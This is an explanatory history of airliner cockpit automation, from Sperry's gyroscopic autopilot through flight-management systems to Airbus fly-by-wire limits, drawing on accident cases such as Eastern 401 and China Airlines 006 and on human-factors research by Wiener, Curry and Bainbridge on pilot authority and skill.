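# Cockpit automation and the changing authority of the airline pilot

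## How an airliner is flown and what the first autopilots took over, 1912 to 1978

Cockpit automation is aircraft equipment that performs tasks pilots once did by hand or in their heads. On a modern airliner it includes the autopilot, which moves the flight controls to hold or reach a set attitude, heading, altitude or path; the autothrottle, which sets engine power; and the flight-management system, a computer that stores the route and can direct the other two. Pilots still fly most takeoffs and landings by hand, but for most of a flight they now set up these systems and check what they do. The change took about a century, and throughout it the law has treated one pilot as the person in charge. Since the 1970s, engineers, regulators and pilots have argued over how much control that pilot has in practice, and whether someone who seldom flies by hand can take over when the equipment fails.

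### Tasks inside tasks

A pilot controls an aeroplane through its attitude (the angle of its nose and wings to the horizon) and its thrust. Pulling back on the control column moves the elevator on the tail and raises the nose. Turning the wheel moves the ailerons on the wings and banks the aircraft, which makes it turn. The pedals move the rudder, which swings the nose left or right. The pilot has to match attitude and thrust. If the pilot reduces power in level flight and the nose stays where it is, the aircraft starts to descend. A descent of this kind led to an accident in 1972.

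The pilot chooses an attitude to follow a path, such as a heading, an altitude or a radio beam down to a runway. The path serves a route, which has to suit the weather, the fuel and the other traffic. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a study for NASA, drew this arrangement as nested control loops, each of which sets the target for the loop inside it. If the aircraft sinks 100 feet below its intended altitude, the pilot reads the altimeter in the intermediate loop and decides to raise the nose by, say, one degree. In the inner loop, the pilot moves the column until the nose has come up by that degree, then keeps it there against the gusts.

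The loops differ mostly in pace. Attitude may need a correction every second or two, while the outer loop, where the pilot manages the route, may need a handful of decisions in an hour. Machines took over the fast work first. Billings thought that this was a real relief to pilots but that each new system also gave them something more to understand and watch.

### The gyroscope takes the inner loop

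Early aircraft were unstable and tiring to fly, and inventors were working on mechanical stabilisers before powered flight existed. Hiram Maxim patented one in 1891, and the Wright brothers were developing their own by 1907. The design that lasted came from the Sperry family of New York, whose company developed its first gyroscopic autopilot in 1912. In June 1914 Lawrence Sperry, then 21, demonstrated it at an aircraft safety competition on the Seine. According to William Scheck's account on HistoryNet, Sperry flew past the judges with both arms in the air, and on the last pass he and his mechanic, Emil Cachin, stood on opposite wings, leaving the pilot's seat empty.

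Lawrence's father, Elmer Sperry (1922), described a later version in *Automatic Pilot for Aeroplanes*, a patent he had applied for in 1918. A spinning gyroscope keeps its axis pointing the same way while the aircraft tilts around it. Sperry attached electrical contact strips to the gyroscope's mounting and a brush to the airframe. When the nose dropped, the brush slid onto one of the strips and closed a circuit. An electromagnetic clutch then coupled the elevator cable to a shaft that a small windmill kept turning, and the elevator brought the nose back up. A follow-up wire shifted the brush as the elevator moved, so that a small tilt produced only a small correction. A matching set of contacts controlled the bank angle.

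The pilot could intervene in two ways. Moving the control handle lightly took the gyroscope out of the circuit and used the motor to make the aircraft climb or bank. When the pilot let go, the gyroscope held the new attitude. Pressing a thumb switch on top of the handle disconnected the gyroscope and separated the gears, so that the pilot moved the control surfaces directly. If the electricity failed, springs separated the gears automatically, and only a lamp alerted the pilot. When the power returned, the gyroscope resumed control automatically, again with only the lamp as notice.

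A pilot who could intervene still had to judge when to do so. The US Navy paid for Lawrence Sperry's research and assigned a lieutenant, Patrick Bellinger, to the test flights. Bellinger kept grabbing the controls whenever the gyroscope seemed slow. On one flight he held back too long, and the aircraft flew into the water off San Diego. Both men were soaked but unhurt. Surprisingly, the crash convinced Bellinger of the device's value.

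### Holding a path

As flights grew longer, aircraft carried autopilots mainly to reduce pilot fatigue. Time reported that the pilot of a Ford aircraft fitted with the Sperry stabiliser hardly touched the controls except at takeoff and landing. In 1933 Wiley Post flew alone around the world with an autopilot that controlled pitch, roll and yaw, and The New York Times predicted that commercial flying would become automatic.

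By then autopilots were extending beyond the inner loop of attitude control. The gyroscope that sensed roll and yaw could also serve as a direction indicator, so the pilot could set a heading and the autopilot would steer to it. Because the gyroscope drifted, the pilot had to reset it against the magnetic compass from time to time. Some autopilots also had a pressure sensor for altitude. The pilot flew to the right height and then engaged the sensor, and the autopilot corrected the pitch whenever the air pressure changed. With altitude hold and heading hold, the pilot chose an altitude and a heading to maintain instead of an attitude.

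Radio signals let the autopilot follow more elaborate paths. From the late 1940s, ground beacons provided bearings and distances along a route, and the instrument landing system (ILS) provided two beams to a runway, the localizer for alignment with the centreline and the glide slope for the angle of descent. Engineers connected the autopilot to these signals, at first with poor results. Bearing lines converge near a beacon, and the early equipment made abrupt turns there. Pilots who wanted to give their passengers a smooth ride routinely took over from the automation, either going back to heading control near a beacon or switching the equipment off.

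The flight director took over the calculations of the intermediate loop and left the pilot to fly the inner loop by hand. SAE International's *Flight Directors* (1954), an engineering standard, covered instruments that show the pilot "the correct control application" for a pre-selected flight plan. A computer compares the aircraft's position with the beam, works out the pitch and bank needed to rejoin it, and displays the result as bars or a symbol on the attitude indicator. The pilot then flies to keep the symbols lined up. Unlike an autopilot, a flight director moves no controls, so the pilot has nothing to disconnect and can ignore it or turn it off.

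Jets made this kind of help valuable because they were faster and less stable than propeller aircraft and needed precise flying near the ground. According to Billings, the flight director let pilots of average ability fly with high precision, though some people worried that they would stop looking at the underlying data. In July 1973, a Delta Air Lines DC-9 struck a sea wall short of the runway at Boston in very poor visibility. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the accident in *Aircraft Accident Report, Delta Air Lines, Inc* (1974). In Billings's reading, the crew followed a flight director that was in the wrong mode (the rule it was applying at the time). It was set to "attitude" when they needed "approach", and they did not check it adequately against the localizer and glide slope.

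Controlling thrust was the other half of the inner loop. Leonard Greene, founder of the Safe Flight Instrument Company, created the first commercial autothrottle. *An extra set of hands*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, dates it to the mid-1950s. A basic autothrottle compares the measured airspeed with the speed the pilot has selected and moves the throttles to reduce the difference. The pilot can disconnect it with a switch or override it by pushing the levers against a clutch. The first systems on jets moved the throttles back and forth roughly enough to disturb passengers, and pilots rarely used them until the controllers improved.

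### Landing in fog

Fog gave the airlines a commercial reason to automate landing, because an aircraft that could not land had to divert and wait. In experiments in the 1920s, crews took bearings on a balloon moored above the fog, according to *Fog Landings for Airliners* (The Spectator, 1963). In 1937 the US Army demonstrated an automatic landing with a Fokker that followed five radio beacons down (*The First Autolanding*, Air & Space Magazine). The British effort lasted longer. The Blind Landing Experimental Unit was putting automatic landing next on its list because it expected general use of the ILS to remove, by itself, much of the difficulty of bad-weather approaches, according to *Automatic Blind Landing* (Taylor, 1945).

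The ILS was not accurate enough for the last stretch of the landing. Charnley's *Blind Landing* describes the unit's solution, in which the aircraft flew down the ILS beams, then switched to a magnetic cable on the ground for alignment and to a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the surface. McManus, at the aircraft maker Hawker Siddeley, summed up the early trials in *Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques*, writing that a standard autopilot could land an aircraft with some extension, given a radio altimeter and an autothrottle.

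Automatic landing reached passengers in stages. On 10 June 1965, a British European Airways Trident landed at Heathrow with 80 passengers aboard, using a system that performed the flare, the raising of the nose just before touchdown. *Ear-to-ground*, a 1965 notice, called it a world first in scheduled service and dated the regulator's approval to only a week earlier. The weather was fair, according to a chronology in the pilots' forum thread *The first autoland in commercial service?*, which also lists rival firsts for the French Caravelle and for Pan American. The Trident was not approved for routine landings in the thickest fog until the 1970s.

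That delay had to do with the limits of the disconnect button as a safeguard. On every earlier device the pilot was the backup, but a pilot who disconnects the autopilot at 50 feet in dense fog may not be able to see the runway. Engineers therefore distinguished "fail-passive" systems, which disconnect after a fault and leave the aircraft in a state the pilot can handle, from "fail-operational" systems, which can lose a component and still complete the landing. The Trident eventually used a fail-operational system with three autopilots that checked one another, so for the last few seconds of a landing the backup for a failed autopilot was another autopilot rather than the pilot.

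### What the captain's authority consisted of

None of this altered the captain's legal position. In the United States, section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency demands, but must report this in writing if the regulator asks. Under the definition AOPA quotes, the pilot in command is the person who has been designated as such before or during the flight and holds the right certificates. A 1964 rule for airlines, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), adds "full control and authority" over the other crewmembers, "without limitation".

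These rules cover people and regulations, but not what a machine must do when the captain disagrees with it. We should therefore distinguish three things that people commonly call "authority": responsibility, the power to override, and skill. Responsibility is the legal matter of who answers for the flight. The power to override is the engineering matter of whether the pilot's input prevails over the equipment's. Skill is the pilot's ability to fly the aircraft well enough to make taking over worthwhile.

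The three came together in the hand-flown airliner, and mostly still did in the 1960s. One exception dated from the propeller era, when an engine failure on takeoff could leave a windmilling propeller that caused dangerous drag. Manufacturers therefore fitted systems that sensed the loss of thrust and turned the blades edge-on to the airflow. Once armed, these systems acted without first alerting the pilot, and several accidents followed when they shut down healthy engines. Billings counted this as the removal of part of the pilot's authority, though the captain's responsibility did not change. Designers later limited the pilot's authority on a much larger scale with envelope protection, software that resists or prevents inputs that would stall or overstress the aircraft.

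### Eastern Air Lines 401

The Lockheed L-1011 that Eastern Air Lines was flying in 1972 had one of the most capable autopilots of its day, and pilots could easily override it. They could switch it off with a lever or with a button on either control wheel, or overpower it by hand at any time. They could also steer without disconnecting the autopilot. In its basic mode, control wheel steering, it held the current attitude, and light pressure on the wheel changed that attitude, much as in Sperry's patent. Pilots could also use altitude hold in this mode, and a push or pull of 15 to 20 pounds on the wheel released the altitude hold.

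On the night of 29 December 1972, Flight 401 was approaching Miami when the green light for the nose landing gear failed to come on. The crew broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and headed west over the Everglades. The captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot, and both then worked on the light fitting, which had jammed. The second officer went below to look at the gear through an optical sight. About five minutes later the aircraft flew into the marsh. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Lockheed L-1011-385-1 TriStar 1 N310EA, Friday 29 December 1972* gives the final toll as 101 dead and 75 survivors.

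The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1973) reconstructs the descent from an unusually good record, 62 measurements from a new digital recorder. The aircraft jolted slightly downward 288 seconds before impact, while the captain was speaking to the second officer. The Board inferred from the timing that he might have leaned on the wheel while turning round and so released altitude hold. Recorder data give firmer evidence that the autopilot was then holding pitch attitude instead of altitude, while still steering to the selected heading. One or both pilots then reduced thrust by hand, perhaps because the speed had crept up. With pitch held steady and thrust reduced, the aircraft sank. In Billings's terms, the autopilot had fallen back from the intermediate loop to the inner loop for vertical control but stayed in the intermediate loop for direction.

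There were few signs of the change in the cockpit. The engage lever stayed where it was and no disconnect warning appeared. An indicator light went out, and so did a caption on each pilot's panel. At 1,750 feet a chime sounded for half a second, but the crew did not react. An amber light should also have flashed, but on Eastern's aircraft it did not operate at low height. A controller who noticed 900 feet on the radar display asked how things were coming along. The radar sometimes showed false altitudes for a few sweeps, and the crew's reply, a request to turn back, sounded normal. Seconds before impact, the first officer asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet.

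The Board said the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes. It found no fault in the aircraft before impact except two burned-out bulbs in the gear light. It also found that the pilots did not know how little force on the wheel would change the aircraft's attitude in control wheel steering. Eastern's policy contributed to this, since it required pilots to use the autopilot's higher "command" modes and so gave them little practice in the basic one. The Board also warned of "overreliance" as the equipment became more dependable, and reported that pilots relied on autopilots more than the designers had anticipated.

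Legal responsibility was clear on Flight 401. The autopilot override worked, and a pilot had probably used it by accident. The captain, Robert Loft, was skilled, with 29,700 flying hours. But his authority, the override and his skill could help only if somebody noticed that the aircraft was descending, and nobody had been told to check for this while the autopilot was engaged.

### Edwards's questions

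Five years later the ergonomist Elwyn Edwards put the problem to designers in general terms. Edwards's complaint, which Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, quotes from papers of 1976 and 1977, was that manufacturers tended to automate whatever they could, whether or not it was desirable, and had made almost no systematic attempt to fit the equipment to human abilities and limits. The criteria for choosing automation that Gawron takes from Edwards are engineering feasibility, cost, reliability, accuracy and commercial competition, none of which concerns the pilot. Edwards wanted designers to ask seven questions:

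1. Do the traditional ways of selecting pilots suit a job of managing and monitoring?
2. What training should pilots get?
3. What happens to manual skill when pilots practise it only occasionally, especially pilots without long experience of earlier, less automatic aircraft?
4. Does a pilot fly worse when an equipment failure brings them suddenly and unexpectedly back into control?
5. Do the usual limits on flying hours make sense for work that is mostly passive monitoring?
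6. Are there drawbacks in cutting the crew to three, or even two?
7. How should the equipment and the crew communicate with each other?

The third question was hard to answer in 1977 because so many captains had learned on older aircraft. Loft had joined Eastern in 1940 and held ratings on the DC-3 and several other propeller airliners. The L-1011's autopilot may have changed such a pilot's habits, but it could not undo three decades of flying by hand. Edwards was asking about later pilots, who would never have that experience.

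## Flight-management computers and the two-pilot crew, 1979 to 1989

Edwards's question about cutting the crew soon became a practical one. By 1980 Boeing was offering two new airliners, the 757 and the 767, that two pilots could fly without a flight engineer, the crew member who looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems on most large jets. Both had a flight-management system (FMS), which extended automation to the outermost of Billings's loops, where the pilot manages the route.

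### One computer for the route, the autopilot and the throttles

Long-range jets already carried inertial navigation systems, computers that worked out the aircraft's position by measuring its accelerations. Before departure the pilots typed in the latitude and longitude of each waypoint (a point on the route), and the autopilot could then steer from one to the next. The typing was prone to error. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), a study for NASA, describes a crew who entered their starting position as a northern latitude when they were south of the equator. The system accepted the entry, and nobody noticed until after takeoff. The aircraft had to go back because the crew could not reset the system in flight.

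The FMS combined this kind of navigation with a stored library of routes and beacons, which pilots could call up by name, and data on how the aircraft climbs, descends and burns fuel at a given weight. It used these to calculate a track over the ground and a height and speed for each part of the flight. Pilots typed their entries on the control and display unit, a keypad with a small screen.

Two modes linked the computer to the older equipment. In lateral navigation (LNAV), the FMS steered the autopilot along the route. In vertical navigation (VNAV), it gave the autopilot a pitch target and the autothrottle a thrust or speed target so that both followed the same plan. On earlier jets, the pilot had coordinated the two. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward write in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* that a crew could program the 757 or 767 to fly itself from shortly after takeoff until the landing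 rollout.

Pilots could still work at a lower level of automation. They could select a heading, speed, altitude or rate of descent directly on the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons above the instruments. They could also disconnect everything and fly by hand.

### One descent, three ways

Suppose an airliner cruising at 35,000 feet has to cross a point near its destination at 3,000 feet. Pilots use a rule of thumb of three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet, so the 32,000-foot descent takes 32 × 3 = 96 nautical miles. Starting down too early wastes fuel at low altitude, while starting too late means the aircraft arrives high and fast.

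A pilot flying by hand, with the autothrottle and flight director off, calculates where to start the descent, waits until the crossing point is 96 miles away, then closes the throttles and lowers the nose. At a ground speed of 420 knots the aircraft covers seven miles a minute, so it has to descend at about 2,300 feet per minute. The pilot repeats the calculation on the way down. With 60 miles to go, the aircraft should be at 23,000 feet, which is 20,000 feet above the crossing altitude. If the altimeter reads 26,000, the aircraft is 3,000 feet high, the equivalent of nine miles of descent, and the pilot can extend the speed brakes. A pilot who makes an error is likely to find it, because flying the descent requires repeating the calculation. The other pilot can do the same calculation as a check.

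With autopilot selections, the pilot still does the calculation but no longer moves the control column. At 96 miles the pilot sets 3,000 feet in the altitude window, chooses a descent mode and dials in 2,300 feet per minute. The autopilot holds that rate and the autothrottle controls the speed, but neither accounts for the crossing point. If the pilot dials 1,300 by mistake, the aircraft will descend smoothly at that rate and, at the same ground speed, reach the crossing point about 14,000 feet too high. Everything will look normal unless one of the pilots compares height with distance, which the task no longer requires.

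With the FMS, the crew type the crossing altitude against the waypoint, perhaps an hour beforehand. The computer works out where to start down, usually better than the rule of thumb does, because it accounts for weight, planned speeds and any winds the crew have entered. The pilots set a lower altitude on the mode control panel to permit the descent, and VNAV then flies it. If someone types 13,000 feet instead of 3,000, the computer plans to lose only 22,000 feet, which takes 66 miles by the rule, and the aircraft stays at cruising height for 30 miles too long. The displayed path and the autopilot's behaviour still agree, since both come from the same wrong number. A pilot can catch the mistake by checking the entry, or by still working out the 96-mile descent distance by hand, a calculation the computer was meant to replace.

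*Transition to Glass* (Wiener, Chute and Moses, 1999) reprints two pilots' reports to NASA's confidential incident scheme that show how this went in practice. In one, a controller told a crew to descend from 37,000 to 33,000 feet by a certain point. The crew tried twice to set up the descent with the computer's full functions, then fell back on its simpler ones. They were just starting down when the controller asked whether they would make it. They had nine miles left, and by the rule they needed 12. In the other report, a pilot in training was cleared to 24,000 feet but selected 10,000 by mistake, and then both pilots looked down to program the descent path. The aircraft had descended through 22,000 feet before a controller asked for its altitude. The reports were chosen for their subject, so they don't show how often such things happened. In both cases, though, a controller asked a question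 that a pilot doing the old calculation would have asked earlier.

### The third seat

The flight engineer was the latest of several crew members to be removed from the cockpit. Better radios had made the radio operator unnecessary, and inertial navigation had replaced the navigator. The engineer sat at a side panel and ran the fuel, hydraulic, electrical and pressurisation systems, which needed constant attention on older jets. By 1980 crews also had many alerts to monitor. Wiener and Curry report 188 separate warnings and cautions on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the 747.

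On the 757 and 767, Boeing automated most of these systems and showed their faults together on screens in front of the pilots. The engine indicating and crew alerting system (EICAS) displayed engine readings and a list of messages coloured by urgency. If the engineer's work was mainly watching gauges and operating switches, these changes removed much of it.

Airlines adopted automation to save money on labour and fuel. Wiener and Curry put jet fuel at about 38 cents a gallon in 1978 and 70 cents by the end of 1979, and cite an analysis of one major US carrier in which a 3% saving in fuel could raise profits by 23%. Automation promised savings of that size through better climbs and descents. Labour was another large cost, though Wiener and Curry declined to join the debate over whether crews should have two or three members.

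The Air Line Pilots Association, the main American pilots' union, wanted three-person crews. It was concerned more with busy and abnormal moments than with cruising, and argued that a third crew member could watch for other aircraft near airports, work on a failure while the other two flew, and help if a pilot fell ill. Jobs were at stake too. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing also designed a three-crew flight deck for the 767 in case unions or regulators insisted on one.

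In 1981, with the union threatening a stoppage, the Reagan administration appointed a three-member President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement. It found that two pilots could safely fly the new aircraft, and the union accepted the result. In a passage Billings quotes, the task force said it believed that "from an aircraft systems standpoint" the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310 might be even safer than existing types, because their systems were more reliable, had more backups and gave the crew better information. It also looked at the DC-9-80, a more automated version of a two-pilot aircraft already in service, and concluded that automation had changed the number of the pilot's tasks but not their nature, and that the "role of the pilot is unchanged".

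The argument about systems was a good one, because equipment that fails less often and shows its failures clearly needs less looking after. The remark about the pilot's role is harder to accept for the 757 and 767. A pilot who once judged a descent and now checks a computer's plan for it has a different task, which needs a different kind of attention.

Ten years of service gave the task force some support. Billings found that US airline accident rates had stayed level or fallen since highly automated two-pilot aircraft arrived, and Wiener and colleagues wrote in 1999 that the decision "proved to be wise". The accident rates cannot isolate the effect of removing the flight engineer, because the new aircraft also had better engines and wings, and air traffic control and warning equipment improved over the same years. They still make it hard to argue that two-pilot flying was dangerous in itself.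 Decades later, proposals for single-pilot flying used similar reasoning about workload and reliability.

The flight engineer's absence was most noticeable when something unusual happened. In *The Introduction of New Cockpit Technology*, Curry (1985) collected the experiences of early 767 crews. One pilot reported a temporary loss of engine power that also blanked the screens. When the displays worked, they were so full of messages that the pilot could make out only the one red warning and could not tell whether the engines were running or windmilling. The pilot felt that a third person would have been useful, more for working out what was wrong than for carrying out procedures.

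Another crew had both bulbs fail in a landing-gear light, similar to the failure on Eastern 401. They had to abandon the approach while the first officer left his seat to search for spares in the dark. Boeing had put the spare bulbs out of reach because it assumed nobody would need them in flight.

### Wiener and Curry ask whether, not how

Two congressional reports had named automation as a safety problem for the coming decade, but nobody could say exactly what the problem was. In 1979, NASA's Ames Research Center assigned the question to its engineer Renwick Curry and Earl Wiener, a visiting researcher from the University of Miami. In their 1980 paper, Curry and Wiener argued that designers could now automate almost any cockpit function and therefore had to ask whether they should. They suspected that airliners might already be too automated.

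Wiener and Curry acknowledged the benefits of the equipment. They credited the ground proximity warning system, an alarm that sounds when an aircraft gets dangerously close to terrain, with a dramatic fall in crashes into the ground. They also drew a useful distinction between automating control, where the pilot monitors the machine, and automating monitoring, where the machine checks the pilot. People tended to confuse the two, but a designer can include a lot of one and little of the other. Pilots face high workload and fatigue when there is little of either, while Wiener and Curry expected a great deal of both to lead to boredom, complacency and an erosion of competence.

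They also worried about reliability. Pilots whose equipment fails constantly expect trouble and become good at dealing with it, while those whose equipment almost never fails seldom need to. The danger may lie in between, where a device works well enough for pilots to trust it but still fails often enough that they have to step in. They offered this conjecture as a question for research.

In some of their cases, automation caused the error it was meant to prevent. In March 1979 a Nord 262, a twin-engined propeller aircraft of Swift Aire Lines, took off from Los Angeles. A broken hose in a sensing mechanism made the right propeller feather automatically, turning its blades edge-on to the airflow although the engine was healthy. Automatic feathering is meant to stop a crew from shutting down the wrong engine in a hurry, but this crew then shut down the left engine, the only one still driving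 the aircraft. The aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

The evidence on flying skill came from training departments. When first officers on wide-body jets with sophisticated autopilots gained enough seniority to become captains on older, simpler aircraft, instructors noticed that their handling had suffered. One training manager wrote that good first officers had become inactive or complacent after only eight or nine months on the L-1011. His airline doubled their allotted en-route training when they moved to the Boeing 707. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident that investigators had blamed on a loss of skill, and pilots seemed able to regain their skill by switching off the autopilot for a while before the move. But these pilots had already learned the skill once, so their recovery did not answer Edwards's question about later pilots.

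### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, developed worries like these into a general argument in "Ironies of Automation", published in the journal *Automatica* in 1983. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators watch a process from a control room, but her reasoning applies to a cockpit with little change.

"Ironies of Automation" (1983) begins with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove the operator from the system. But designers also make errors, and those errors cause problems in operation. Designers also leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that may come with little support. The operator usually still has to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it is not.

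Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Because the operator takes over when something has gone wrong, the task will probably be harder than ordinary manual control. Bainbridge concluded that the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than before, even though automation has removed the practice.

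The operator also needs to know what state the process is in. People who control a plant by hand have a mental picture of it, built from their recent actions and the results. Bainbridge noted that such operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge doubted that the operator could build up a picture of the system's state by monitoring it carefully, because experiments on vigilance had found that even well-motivated people cannot keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens. An automatic alarm could alert the operator, but somebody would still have to notice if the alarm failed. If designers chose a computer because it makes decisions faster or better than a person, a person cannot properly check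 those decisions as the computer makes them.

The last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most spending on operator training. Early automated plants benefited from operators who had learned by hand, but the next generation would not have that background. Simulators can help, but nobody can program them for unforeseen failures.

Bainbridge did no experiments on pilots, and the argument that operators lose manual skill through lack of practice fits pilots less well than plant operators. Airline pilots still flew takeoffs and many landings by hand, so they never spent months away from the controls. But takeoffs and landings gave them little practice at flying an airliner at 41,000 feet, where the range between too slow and too fast is much narrower. The points about monitoring and about knowing the state of the machine apply to the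 cockpit almost unchanged.

Bainbridge also warned that an automatic controller can hide a slowly developing fault by compensating for it, so that the operator sees no trend until the situation is beyond control. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. Wiener and Curry had complained of the same problem in autopilots, which had a "disconcerting way of failing 'gracefully'". Their example was a Pan American 707 over the Atlantic whose autopilot disengaged unnoticed at 36,000 feet. The aircraft lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it.

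### China Airlines 006

Two years after Bainbridge's paper, an autopilot that was working normally hid a problem in much this way. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to Los Angeles, was at 41,000 feet about 300 miles northwest of San Francisco when its outer right-hand engine lost power. With more thrust on the left than on the right, the aircraft tended to yaw and roll to the right. A pilot flying by hand would normally correct this with left rudder. The 747's autopilot did not use the rudder in cruise, so it turned the control wheel to the left and kept the wings level with only the ailerons and spoilers.

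The autopilot was also holding altitude, which three engines could not sustain at that height and speed, so the aircraft slowed. As it slowed, the autopilot had to turn the control wheel further. The captain left the autopilot on and concentrated on the falling airspeed while the flight engineer tried to restore the engine. When the autopilot reached the limit of its control, the aircraft began to roll right. The captain then disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose, but had applied no rudder to replace the correction it had been making. The 747 rolled over and dived into cloud. The captain regained control at 9,500 feet, after a fall of more than 31,000 feet that tore pieces off the tail. Only two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

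The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and named overreliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also recognised that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. The captain had the authority to take over at any time, and the disconnect switch worked. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the growing force needed to keep the wings level. With the autopilot engaged, the captain could have seen how far the wheel had turned, but he was looking elsewhere, and the aircraft was already close to its limits when he took control.

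The accident does not resolve the question of crew size. The 747SP was an older design with a flight engineer's station, and the flight also carried relief crew. The flight engineer was busy with the engine, the kind of task for which the union wanted a third crew member, and nobody was watching the control wheel.

### What the first crews thought

Wiener and Curry next asked pilots about the new aircraft. Curry's study covered the 767 at three airlines. He sat in on ground school, rode in the cockpit on about 40 ordinary flight segments and analysed 102 questionnaires that pilots returned between February and July 1983.

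More than 86% of the pilots enjoyed flying the aircraft more than older types. 79% used the automatic devices a lot because they found them useful, although 31% agreed that they used them mainly because the company wanted it. Pilots praised the electronic map, which drew the aircraft's position on its planned route, and the autothrottle, which saved "fooling around setting power". At least one airline's 767s did not have VNAV yet, so not all of these pilots could have flown the third kind of descent.

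The pilots disagreed about whether automation reduced their workload overall, with 47% saying it did and 36% saying it did not. When Curry reversed the statement to say that automation does not reduce workload because there is more to watch, 53% agreed and 37% disagreed, so the wording affected which view had more support. Near airports, where controllers often changed the plan at short notice, many pilots found the computer too slow to reprogram.

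About a quarter of the pilots reported confusion, their own or a colleague's, over how the autothrottle and autopilot worked together. One described extending the speed brakes to lose height, and the throttles added power. At least six times while riding in the cockpit, Curry watched a pilot try to correct an unwanted manoeuvre by changing modes or entering new values, which either brought no immediate improvement or made things worse. The pilot seemed less sure of the situation with each new entry. Others switched off the autopilot, flew by hand and set the system up again. Curry thought many pilots needed training to "turn it off", which goes against the natural wish to make an expensive system work as intended.

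In the questionnaire, 87% of pilots said they hand-flew part of every trip to maintain their skills, usually with the flight director on. While 80% thought that colleagues who overused automation would fly less well as a result, only 63% worried about their own flying. Curry reported that his data did not indicate any loss of skill, but questionnaires and cockpit visits could hardly have measured one, and researchers did not test for it in simulators until later.

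Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, followed Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines for three years. The length of the study matters because Curry had studied his pilots in their first months, when any new machine is confusing. Wiener asked the pilots to respond to 36 statements on a five-point scale. Most were flying their first automated airliner, but by the second round the median pilot had 1,100 hours on the type.

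The enthusiasm had lasted. Wiener reported in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, a later summary of the findings, that the equipment worked as advertised and was highly reliable. Pilots had mixed feelings about workload, errors and their ability to manage the flight. They spent less time looking outside near airports, where other aircraft were most likely to be. They rated their training well but thought it emphasized the automation too much and the basics too little. Air traffic control often prevented them from using VNAV as its designers had intended. The choice between two and three pilots was "still at issue" among them years after the task force's decision.

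Wiener's pilots split almost evenly on the statement that automation does not reduce workload. Opinion had shifted a little by 1998, when Hutchins and colleagues put 15 of Wiener's 36 statements to 757 and 767 pilots at another airline and received 562 usable replies. These pilots had more than twice as much experience on the type and tended to think that automation did reduce workload. They still agreed that the aircraft sometimes surprised them, though slightly less than Wiener's pilots had, and more of them felt like "button pushers". Only about a fifth of the pilots who received the survey returned it, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

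Hutchins and colleagues also analysed which answers tended to go together. The strongest pattern separated positive statements about automation from negative ones. The next strongest appeared to concern the pilot's authority, although the researchers had not set out to ask about it. Statements about the pilot's direct control of the aircraft, such as losing flying skills or being surprised by what the aircraft did, were at one end, and statements about supervising the automation that flew it were further along.

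## Fly-by-wire and the limits placed on the pilot, 1988 to 1999

The 757 and 767 pilots who felt like button pushers could still switch off the automation and move the elevators and ailerons themselves. Pilots of the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, had less direct control because the aircraft is fly-by-wire. When the pilot moves the sidestick, a short lever beside the seat, it sends an electrical signal to computers, which work out how far to move the control surfaces. The computers stay in the circuit even when the autopilot, autothrust and flight director are all off, and Airbus programmed them with limits that the pilot cannot exceed.

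### What the sidestick commands

On an older airliner, the position of the control column sets the angle of the elevator, and the effect of a given pull depends on the airspeed. In normal law, the A320's usual mode, the pilot commands the aircraft's response instead. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an online safety encyclopedia entry about the larger A330 that mostly applies to the A320 too, explains that pulling or pushing the stick commands a load factor, the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. A given pull produces the same load factor at any speed. When the pilot centres the stick, the computers hold 1 g, the load factor in level flight, so the aircraft keeps to its path. Moving the stick sideways commands a rate of roll.

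The computers also adjust the trim, the setting of the tail that lets an aircraft fly steadily with no force on the controls. Pilots of conventional aircraft have to retrim whenever the speed changes. This is a chore, but it also helps them notice a loss of speed, because a slowing aircraft drops its nose unless the pilot pulls back. In normal law, pilots do not get this cue until the aircraft is close to its limits. Airbus supplies other cues, including a spoken "speed, speed, speed" when the aircraft is low and losing energy.

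At bank angles up to 33 degrees, the aircraft holds whatever angle it has when the pilot centres the stick. Beyond that, it rolls back to 33 degrees when the pilot releases the stick, and holding the stick hard over produces no more than 67 degrees. In a level turn, only the vertical part of the lift supports the aircraft, so the load factor is 1/cos(bank angle), or 1.2 g at 33 degrees and about 2.6 g at 67. The steepest permitted bank therefore almost coincides with the separate 2.5 g limit on load factor. According to Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, Airbus designed the structure for this load, with a further 50% in reserve.

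The most important limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. Lift grows with this angle up to a critical value, beyond which the wing stalls and lift falls, whichever way the nose is pointing. In normal law, if the pilot pulls the stick fully back, the computers hold the aircraft at a maximum angle a little short of the stall. A related function, alpha floor, automatically applies full thrust.

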